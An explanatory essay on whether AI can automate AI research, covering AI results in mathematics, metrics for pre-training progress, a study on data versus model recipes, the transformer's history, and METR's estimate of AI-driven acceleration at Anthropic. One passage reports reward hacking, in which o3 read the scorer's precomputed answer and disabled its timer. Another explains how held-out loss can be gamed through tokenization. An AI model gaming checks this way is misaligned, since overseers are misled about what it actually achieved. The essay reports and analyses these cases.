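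The best hint of AI choosing its own questions comes from August, when Claude failed to solve a problem but found a result about primes that nobody had asked for. Anthropic says Claude volunteered to write the work up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. This initiative was modest, because the result was close to the problem people had set, and the account comes from the company that makes Claude.

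### How long it took

AI went from failing at sums in 2023 to Navier–Stokes in about three years, and it covered the stretch from DeepMind's silver medal in about two. Progress was fastest at the end. Williams notes that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model, came exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement.

The three-year figure exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, because it compares one model answering a simple question with thousands of copies of an unreleased model working for 88 hours at a cost of millions of dollars. Some of the gain came from spending more on each problem. AI companies also choose which results to announce, and nobody outside them knows how many problems their models failed to solve. "Better than experts" therefore means that AI has settled a growing number of precisely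 stated questions that experts had failed to solve, not that it would beat them on any such question. The use of AI in mathematics has nonetheless spread well beyond the companies' own announcements. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of all new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, and it thinks the true share is probably much higher.

Experts did not expect the latest results. In October, weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao said on a podcast that AI still could not make headway on the Riemann hypothesis, and guessed that people and AI together might make progress on it around 2050. The proof appeared five weeks later. A panel of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

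People working closely with the models had little warning either. Buckmaster wrote that his project with Alpöge went slowly for most of a year, and that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August and helped to prove it in November. In mathematics, at least, one model's failure was very weak evidence of what its successors could do three months later.

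## Can progress in AI research be checked by machine? The case of pre-training data

Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at, and that it suits AI better in one respect, because it depends less on new theory. He argues that inventing topology or group theory mattered far more to mathematicians than settling any single conjecture. They would gain little from a machine that settled thousands of arbitrary conjectures. AI companies mainly want cheaper training or smarter models, and he says the last decade and a half of deep learning has needed little new theory. A company could try thousands of arbitrary changes to its training recipe and keep every one that helped.

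In this analogy, the claim "this change makes the model better" corresponds to a conjecture. Mass trial and error works only if a machine can check such claims without human judgment each time, so someone first has to choose a numerical measure of "better".

### Four ways to measure a better model

In his reply to critics, Patel offered four such numbers. He relies most on held-out loss, which he calls "the basis of pre-training progress". Computing it takes little time, and nearly all the work of a test is in training the models that researchers want to compare. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He was answering an OpenAI proposal to pace AI development using perplexity, another form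 of loss.

The crudest way to cheat on held-out loss is to train on text that resembles or contains the test text. Another way is to change how text is split into tokens. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of one quarter, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. If a developer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the average loss per token falls to 0.69, though the model is no better at predicting the word. Careful researchers correct for this, but an automated search without that correction could select the change as an improvement within hours.

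Loss, even when measured honestly, also leaves out what a model learns after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the losses of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index that combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but AECI scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the three, about 0.876, but scores 137, well below o3. Patel offers loss as a measure of pre-training only, so these figures don't refute him, but he needs another measure for what models learn afterward.

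His next suggestion is to time how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. People are much better at this than current AI, and it comes close to the ability to learn on the job that he found missing in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, already has a similar test. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play a wilderness board game repeatedly, taking notes, and the score shows whether they improve. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would be unlikely to have memorised it, and one played almost entirely with cards so that the test would need little spatial reasoning. Each model has to play the game many times, so the test costs more than a multiple-choice exam, but far less than a training run.

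A company could do well on such a test by training its model on thousands of similar games. The next game would still be new to the model, but learning games would be a familiar task, so the score would no longer be much evidence that the model could learn to edit videos. EBR-bench also lets models improve by reading their own notes, which is useful but is the same method Patel's saxophone students use.

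Patel also proposes training a model only on texts written before 1700 and seeing how fast it works out general relativity. This would test whether AI can come up with a new theory, which the results in mathematics have not shown. Physicists would recognise a correct answer quickly, but it would be expensive to pre-train a separate model for every recipe under test, on a small and peculiar collection of books. One modern footnote or editor's preface left in the collection could reveal the answer, as could a researcher who knows the theory and asks leading questions.

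Failure would be hard to interpret, because even the best physicist of 1700 might not have been able to derive general relativity from the books available. Einstein drew on the geometry of curved space and the theory of electromagnetism, both developed in the nineteenth century, and astronomers did not identify the anomaly in Mercury's orbit that supported his theory until 1859. If nearly every model fails, the test also cannot distinguish a slightly better recipe from a slightly worse one, as a company making thousands of small changes needs to do.

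The number of open mathematical problems solved is the hardest of the four to fake, because a proof checker will reject a bad proof. It can still mislead, since a company can choose easy problems or spend more on each attempt. It is also a poor guide to general ability, as Patel's experience with video editing suggests.

### Cindy Wu's objection

Cindy Wu, replying to the essay on X, wrote that Patel "elides the hard problem by saying AI will just automate data". She argued that before a company can improve a metric, somebody has to define it so that it resists gaming, then build the data and practice environments that make it meaningful. She called this work "most of the game of making AGI" and said that mistakes in it are costly to fix later.

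She had two familiar problems in mind. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a number used to measure something becomes a worse guide to it once people work to raise the number. For example, an exam that once showed how well pupils understood a subject may show only how well they prepared for the exam. Reward hacking occurs when an AI model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method without doing the task.

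In June 2025, METR reported on a test in which it had asked o3 to write faster code for a graphics chip, one of a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. o3's program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the function the software needed to time it properly. The score alone looked like a breakthrough, but a person reading the code could see the trick.

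Patel split Wu's objection in two. The first part was whether good measures exist. He answered with the four above and added that real advances in learning methods show up on many measures at once. Requiring improvement on several unrelated tests is a reasonable defence against cheating, and a company that does so will catch many false gains, because a trick that falsifies the result of one speed test will not help a model learn a board game. But real improvements often help on one test and not on another, and then someone has to decide which test matters more.

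Patel's interviewer, Max Farrens, said he still didn't understand where the data would come from. Patel answered that better data has come from work that machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in anything else. If that is right, AI that can replace those researchers can improve the data too. His evidence was a study he had paid for. He put its computing cost very roughly at tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps as much as $100,000.

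### What Patel and Han tested

Patel ran the study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, and published it as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They wanted to know how much of the improvement in pre-training came from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public data set. (In his reply to critics, Patel says the study runs to 2026.) A recipe includes the architecture and details such as the optimiser, the rule for how far to shift each parameter after a prediction.

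The recipes begin with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, an openly published model. The data sets begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and end with UltraFineWeb. By then the makers of public data sets were starting from scrapes of the whole web and filtering them more elaborately, for example by training a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

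Patel and Han then mixed the years. They trained the 2019 recipe on the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe on the 2019 data, and so on through all 49 combinations at one computing budget. They also compared results across five budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, repeating each run at least three times from different random starting points. They counted operations with the usual approximation

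C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the tokens, and D is the number of training tokens. A budget of 10¹⁹ is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on about 5.8 billion tokens. GPT-3, in 2020, took roughly 30,000 times as much computing. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used held-out loss to find the best balance between parameters and tokens.

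However, they could not use held-out loss for the main comparison. A model does best on text like its training data, so any fixed test text would favour some data sets over others. They instead used OLMES, a score that combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Held-out loss, Patel's leading example of a verifiable measure, was therefore unsuitable for judging the improvements that his own study found most important. Researchers can use it to choose the best model size for a given data set, but not to choose the data set.

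They expressed the results as savings in computing. If a new recipe reaches the same score with a quarter of the operations the old one needed, its gain is fourfold.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han divide the 12.0-fold efficiency gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from models and conclude that data contributed 3.24 times as much. Because these gains multiply, it is more natural to count doublings. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and model recipes about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two thirds of the total.

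The six-year figure in the bottom row, which follows from the annual one, complicates this. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the data to a fixed effect for the recipe explains 88% of the variation in scores among the 49 combinations. If the savings in computing were independent too, the combined gain would be 12.0 times 3.7, or about 44, but it is about 15. At this size, someone who already had the 2025 data seems to have gained little more by adopting the 2025 recipe.

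### How far the result carries

Patel and Han acknowledge that their models were small, and they warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of that work made larger training runs possible. As a run grows, parameter updates can explode or vanish, and the chips can run out of memory. Researchers spent years solving such problems, and an experiment on a tiny model does not measure the benefit of that work.

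The benefit of filtered data may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model has room for almost everything, and heavy filtering would leave so little text that the developer would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than adding lower-quality text. Data's share of progress is therefore probably smaller in the largest models than in these.

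Other researchers had nonetheless suspected something similar. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), on Beren Millidge's website, argues the same about earlier years but notes signs of a change by August 2025. Large companies had begun to adopt bigger changes to architecture, a new optimiser called Muon was starting to displace the standard one, and reinforcement learning had begun to work. Reinforcement learning's success was itself partly due to data, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before there is any success to reward, and pre-training had made models good enough to do so.

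The choice of benchmark also affected the ranking. The Pile, a data set from the early part of the period, combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, and it scored much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han find this unsurprising, since OLMES consists of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which code does little to help with. An automated researcher told to maximise the OLMES score would have thrown out the code and the scientific papers, and would have been right by its only measure, but language models later became most useful for programming. The benchmark measured too little, which was Wu's complaint, even though the score was accurate and nobody cheated.

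### Could AI have made the same gains?

Patel's inference looks sound for filtering. A researcher writes a filter, trains a small model on the remaining data, and compares the scores. The researcher can find out whether the filter raises a benchmark score without understanding medicine. Greenblatt remarked that many past improvements in pre-training data look like things automated researchers could test this way.

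Patel claimed more than this in his reply. He said that the main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training other models. The study supports only the claim about filtering. Patel and Han write that they did not investigate synthetic data, and they call its value a crucial open question. Most of their data sets are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed collection can yield only limited gains. They expect the main source of progress in pre-training to stall if synthetic text cannot add to that collection, though they have no particular reason to think that it can't. Automated researchers might repeat six years of filtering gains very quickly and then have little left to gain from more filtering.

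The larger gap between the study and the claim is that the experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han point out was the source of many of the gains of the last two years. Reinforcement learning data consists of practice tasks, and for office work such as the buyout analysis, an expert has to decide how to score them. Wu had that part of the job in mind, and knowing how to filter web pages doesn't help much with it.

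*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives some support to her view, arguing from the history of the models that their strengths closely follow the supply of good data. Early models were good at recipes, gift ideas and other things common on the internet, but they could not program or do mathematics, where high-quality examples were scarce.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the strongest form of this worry, that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. That is compatible with Patel's first forecast, about AI research, but harder to reconcile with his second, that AI will be expert in every field by 2030.

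### Where a training run differs from a proof

A computer can check even a formal proof of 17 million lines in less than half an hour. Patel and Han spent perhaps tens of thousands of dollars comparing seven recipes and seven data sets in models far too small to sell. The expense alone doesn't make the analogy fail, since AI companies have a lot of computing power, and how much a shortage of it would slow them down is a separate question. The more basic difference is what each kind of check establishes.

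Unlike a proved theorem, the claim that one recipe beats another is true only for a certain model size, data set and test, and it can become false when any of these changes. In the study, for example, the NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at every budget up to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations but worse at 10¹⁹. Patel and Han suspect that the reversal was noise in the OLMES score, because NeoX still had the lower held-out loss on another data set. They may well be right, but they had to use their judgement to choose between two respectable measures that disagreed about which recipe was better.

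Noise causes more trouble as the number of experiments grows. If a company tests 10,000 changes that have no effect, the best of them will appear to beat the original recipe by nearly four standard deviations through luck alone. Researchers can catch such flukes by rerunning the winners, but this takes more computing and isn't needed when a machine checks a proof.

Researchers save money by testing most ideas only on small models. This works when small runs predict large ones, and held-out loss often follows curves smooth enough to make that possible. But the most important ideas may be exceptions. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training grows. Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, raises the same concern in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). If important algorithms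 show their value only at new scales, progress could be much slower for a company that cannot keep enlarging its training runs. He adds that METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic, which counts against this.

Experiments on small models can therefore make heavy filtering look better than it would be in a large model, and can hide the value of changes that keep a large run stable. An AI that tried a million ideas on small models would get very good at improving small models, but somebody would still have to judge which results are likely to hold in an expensive large run. That judgement is much harder to turn into a verifiable task than the experiments themselves.

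### Can AI agents choose what to measure?

METR has begun to test that kind of judgement directly. Its best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long people take to do the same task. In METR's original results, from March 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published a week after Patel's essay, adds longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the paper's full title. METR could time people on the original tasks, but it had to estimate how long they would need for the new, much longer ones.

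One of the open-ended tasks closely matches Wu's objection. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they kept improving exponentially on tasks that a machine can check.

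One would expect this division if Wu is right. Models are very good at raising a given number but much worse at deciding which one matters. John Schulman had made a similar point to Patel in September, when he said that research is held back partly because models can't check their own work well enough.

The same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. The original tasks are both easier to do and easier to check, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty rather than checking.

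But the models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates the work of the newest ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This seems to conflict with the report that none of the designs was useful, though a borderline design may still need a lot of work before anyone would use it. Either way, visible improvement within a year on a task with no automatic check supports Patel's forecast. The rate of improvement is much harder to measure than it was in mathematics, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

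## The transformer case: could the key invention have come two years earlier?

Patel's main historical example of what persistence could achieve is the transformer, which eight researchers working at Google published in June 2017. He credits the claim that it could have come two years sooner to his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher with a "perennially half-finished" blog post on the subject. Their argument starts with attention, which lets a model draw directly on any part of a text. Patel says many researchers had seen before 2017 that attention could make training more parallel and carry information across long sequences.

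### What a transformer does

Most of the best translation systems before 2017 used recurrent neural networks. These read a sentence one token at a time and update a running summary after each. A sentence of *n* tokens therefore takes *n* steps in a row, which wastes the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once. The summary also has to retain information from the first token through every later update.

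A transformer handles all the tokens together. Take the word "it" in "The judge returned the book because it was torn":

1. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original base version. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same.
2. From each token's vector it calculates three shorter ones. Roughly, the query encodes what information would help to interpret the token, the key encodes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value holds that information.
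3. It compares the query for "it" with the key of every token by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A good match gives a high score.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12.
5. The model averages the values using these weights. If it has learned well, the new vector for "it" now contains a lot of information about the book.

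Written for all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where *d* is the length of each key, 64 in the base version. The division by √*d* matters more than it seems to. If the numbers in a query and a key are random with a variance of 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √64, or 8. Softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one token, and training would barely change the parameters.

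The model runs eight of these calculations side by side, called heads, so that each can pick up different relationships. It adds the result to the vector it started with (a residual connection), rescales the numbers (layer normalisation), and passes each token through a small ordinary network. The base version repeats these steps in six layers. A translation model needs one stack of layers to process the source sentence and another to generate the translation, with a mask that blocks the second stack from using later words in the translation.

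### Which parts already existed

| Part | Who published it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from a translation back to its source sentence | Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | September 2014 |
| Repeated attention over stored sentences, without reading word by word | Sukhbaatar and colleagues | March 2015 |
| Residual connections | He and colleagues | December 2015 |
| Attention among the words of one text, inside a recurrent network | Cheng, Dong and Lapata | January 2016 |
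| Attention with no recurrent network, for comparing two sentences | Parikh and colleagues | June 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Ba, Kiros and Hinton | July 2016 |

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) combined these parts in a translator with no recurrent network. They also introduced the scaling by √*d*, the multiple heads and a way of encoding positions with sine waves.

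The publication dates count against the claim of two years. In June 2015 nobody had published residual connections, layer normalisation or the recurrence-free attention of Parikh and colleagues. Somebody who only combined published ideas would not have had all the parts until July 2016, and so could have saved at most eleven months. To save two years, an AI would also have had to invent some of the missing parts or find substitutes for them.

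### How the search might have gone

Douglas had not finished his version when Patel's essay appeared, but the record is enough to reconstruct one. A searcher in mid-2015 could have started with Bahdanau's translator, removed the recurrent network that reads the source sentence, and let the source words attend to each other instead. The first results would probably have been poor, because the model would have had no information about word order. Position vectors would have fixed that, and Sukhbaatar's group already had a version of them.

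The missing parts would have mattered most in the next experiment, stacking several layers, because the signals that adjust the parameters tend to vanish or explode in deep networks. The searcher had rough substitutes. Highway networks, from May 2015, carry a layer's input forward through adjustable gates, and residual connections are much like them without the gates. Batch normalisation, from that February, rescales numbers in a different way from layer normalisation. After stacking layers, the searcher could have replaced the recurrent network that writes the translation, added the mask, and tried several heads.

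A lack of computing power would not have prevented the transformer's invention two years earlier. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model in 12 hours on eight P100 chips. At the speed they assumed in their paper for the older K40, which Nvidia had sold since 2013, eight chips would have needed about 31 hours, or nine days for the larger model. The K40's smaller memory might have slowed training further. A thousand trials of the base model would have used about 250,000 chip-hours, or 3.3 × 10²¹ operations. That is three times what Vaswani and colleagues estimate Google had used to train one earlier set of English–French translation models.

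### Would the scores have pointed the way?

Researchers scored translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. In the table below, an ensemble is several trained models that translate together.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Operations to train, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
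| MoE, the best earlier single model | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, the best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

(The paper's abstract and results table give 41.8 for the big model in French, but its text gives 41.0, which would put it behind the best ensemble.)

In German the signal was very strong, since the base model beat the best earlier single model with a sixth of the computing. In French the same model scored below every rival in the paper, but it used at least thirty times less computing. A searcher who looked only at the score might have given up, while a careful one would have tried a bigger model.

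The paper also reports scores for variations on the finished design. On a separate set of test sentences, the base model scored 25.8, a version with one head 24.9, and a version with two layers 23.7. The base model scored 1.5 points higher on the main German test. If the two-layer version gained as much, it would score about 25 there, slightly above GNMT. So a searcher who had most of the design right could have improved it a point at a time.

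Getting that far is harder to assess. Vaswani and colleagues give no scores for a transformer without residual connections or layer normalisation, the parts a searcher in mid-2015 lacked. If the model trains badly until several parts are in place, a searcher would learn little from the scores before then. Suppose the literature contains 20 plausible ideas. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of them, close to the budget of a thousand runs, but 38,760 ways to choose six. An AI would work out from each failed run what to try next rather than choosing blindly, and how well it did that would matter more than how many runs it had.

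Even with a good measure, the search could have got details wrong. Label smoothing, which trains the model to be less sure of its predictions, raised the BLEU score from 25.3 to 25.8 but worsened the held-out loss from 1.54 to 1.59, so a search that minimised loss would have rejected it.

### The trouble with hindsight

*adaptNMT* (2024), a paper about translation software, calls it "a natural line of investigation" to ask whether attention could do most of the work by itself. It did not look so natural at the time. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers spent the two years before the transformer mostly modifying attention or applying it to new tasks. Others wanted to get rid of recurrent networks too, but replaced them with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. In 2016 Łukasz Kaiser, who became one of the transformer's inventors, co-wrote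 a paper called *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*

In March 2017 Denny Britz and colleagues at Google published the results of a large search, comparing translation architectures on the same English–German task. They used more than 250,000 chip-hours, about as much as the thousand trials above, and every translator they tested was recurrent. Their work helped Vaswani and colleagues, who cite one of its findings when they explain why they scaled the dot products. But no amount of trial and error with recurrent models could have produced a transformer. Somebody had to propose replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with doing so.

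This weakens Patel's argument but doesn't refute it. Human researchers have to choose a few directions, and in 2015 recurrent networks looked like the sensible choice. A company with thousands of automated researchers could assign some of them to unfashionable ideas with little loss to its other work. But they might not pursue those ideas seriously, having learned from papers that nearly all recommended recurrent networks.

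*You Could've Invented Transformers*, on Gwern Branwen's website, sketches a lesson that would lead a student to the design through a series of small improvements. It supports Patel on persistence, saying that the real invention took "a huge amount of trial-and-error". The transformer paper likewise credits Niki Parmar with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". But the sketch is openly an imaginary history, and two of its steps, dynamic convolutions and an architecture called MLP-Mixer, came after the transformer. It calls the move from dynamic convolutions to attention the trickiest step. A real researcher would have had a better start than the imaginary student, because Bahdanau had already supplied the basic idea of attention by 2014.

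Another limit noted in the sketch is that small experiments would not have revealed what transformers can do with billions of parameters. The largest model in the 2017 paper had 213 million. This hardly matters for the invention itself, since a better translator was reason enough to continue, and the design's usefulness beyond translation emerged later. It matters more for deciding which ideas to drop, because a search that kept only the winner in 2017 would have discarded a valuable idea, mixture of experts (MoE). MoE, which sends each token through only a few of many small networks, lost to the transformer in the table above, but developers later built it into transformers. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on Philipp Dubach's website, reports that more than 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use it.

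The transformer could have been found without better chips, but most of its later value depended on them. Training GPT-3 would have taken a machine with eight K40s more than 300 years. If the transformer had been invented in 2015, the large language models that followed would not all have arrived two years sooner, because companies would still have had to wait for better chips or buy far more of the old ones.

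### An algorithm that AI did find

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a documented case of the kind of search Patel has in mind. Language models propose changes to a program, the system runs each new version, and further changes build on the best ones. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that AlphaEvolve made part of the code behind Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if that code took up about 5% of the training time.

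A 1% saving is worth having when training costs so much, and Google's engineers had presumably already tried to make the code fast. But it would take almost 180 independent savings of 1% to match the transformer's sixfold saving in German translation. AlphaEvolve was also improving existing code, and it could measure success by how long the code took to run. This is good evidence that AI can be persistent in AI research, but it shows much less about whether AI would have dropped the recurrent network.

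### What one case can show

The transformer is a good counterexample to the view that major advances in AI always need a deep new theory. Its inventors had a clear target, tests that took little compute, and mostly borrowed parts, and by mid-2016 more researchers trying more combinations might well have found it sooner. But this one case doesn't show how many other advances were like it. Patel chose an invention already known to have succeeded, and nobody has counted the combinations that looked just as promising in 2015 and led nowhere.

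In September, Charlie O'Neill offered Patel a different sort of example, the origin of GPT. According to 张's account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill separates research towards a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance, and he puts GPT in the second group. DeepMind had hoped to reach intelligence through games, but Alec Radford of OpenAI chose instead to train a model to predict the next token of a large body of text. Trying to improve translation scores would not have led him to that choice. O'Neill thinks nobody yet knows whether AI can make such a leap.

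Modern language models depend on both inventions. An AI that could produce only the first kind might make a company's existing methods far cheaper and still need a person to suggest what is worth training a model to do next.

Asking today's models to reinvent the transformer would prove little, because they were all trained on text that describes it. A fairer test would take a model trained only on text from before June 2015 and give it the English–German translation task and enough computing power for a thousand runs. The test would check whether the model ever tried a translator without a recurrent network.

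## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic: how much AI speeds up AI research

The history of the transformer can only suggest what AI researchers might have achieved. For evidence of what AI already contributes, Patel relies mainly on METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems and informs the public about their risks. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speedup is due to AI.

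### What METR saw, and on what terms

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed some fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of the information it examined, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

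The unreleased models' scores were especially useful. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR could date each of these models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, and so compare it with the released ones. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to tell readers when a redaction mattered to a finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

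One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Mowshowitz says, however, that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it did not start out with its conclusion.

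### How AECI turns many tests into one number

METR needed to compare models from 2024 with models from late 2026, which is difficult because no single test suits both. A test that was hard in 2024 is now too easy, and the older models would score close to zero on a new one. AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, deals with this by a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

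score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit a large table of results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link those tests.

If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, three units to 95%, and four to 98%. The units are arbitrary, and only differences in capability are meaningful. Researchers rescale the units, which is why Epoch AI can list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 in its public index.

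Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the public data with the internal data, so AECI scores can't be compared with scores on the public index.

The formula also shows why easy tests measure capability poorly. It treats a rise in score from 95% to 98% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%, although a few badly written questions could account for the first rise. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning its models score close to full marks.

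### A rate of progress that roughly doubled

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025, measured by AECI scores, with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The new trend is about 29 points a year, a figure that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses in several redrawn versions of METR's chart. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which would have been about 15 points a year.

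| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. The estimate also ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9, depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. METR says most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

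METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. One is that the main analysis understated Anthropic's earlier figures. The company would then have been improving faster before October 2025 than it seemed, and 1.9 would be too high. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. AECI rates a test's difficulty by how well models do on it, so a test that rivals had trained their models for would look easier than it is. A Claude model that did well on it without such training would get too little credit, and 1.4 would be too low. METR does not choose between the two explanations, which have opposite implications for Patel's argument.

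METR's conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast therefore depends on more than AECI. Most of the team reached this conclusion, and they also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### How much of the increase comes from AI

Anthropic was adding computing power throughout both periods, so both rates already include the effect of steady growth. Computing power could explain the acceleration only if its growth had also sped up. METR saw how much computing power Anthropic had used for each kind of training, and says it is confident that faster growth was not the cause. Readers have to take METR's word for this because, as dprkay complains, Anthropic let METR share almost none of the relevant data.

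Factors other than AI could also explain the speed-up. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another gave a "favored interpretation" that Anthropic redacted, noting only that it was a factor other than AI. But another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up to credit to AI.

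METR thinks other factors probably had a large influence on the acceleration in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, "perhaps" 80%. This number is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, and the public report gives no calculation for it.

If the guess is right, a short sum gives the AI-attributed acceleration, the part of the speed-up that AI causes by doing research. The rate rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9, and AI caused 80% of that:

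1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

So AI alone would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. The answer depends heavily on both inputs:

| Total rate | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
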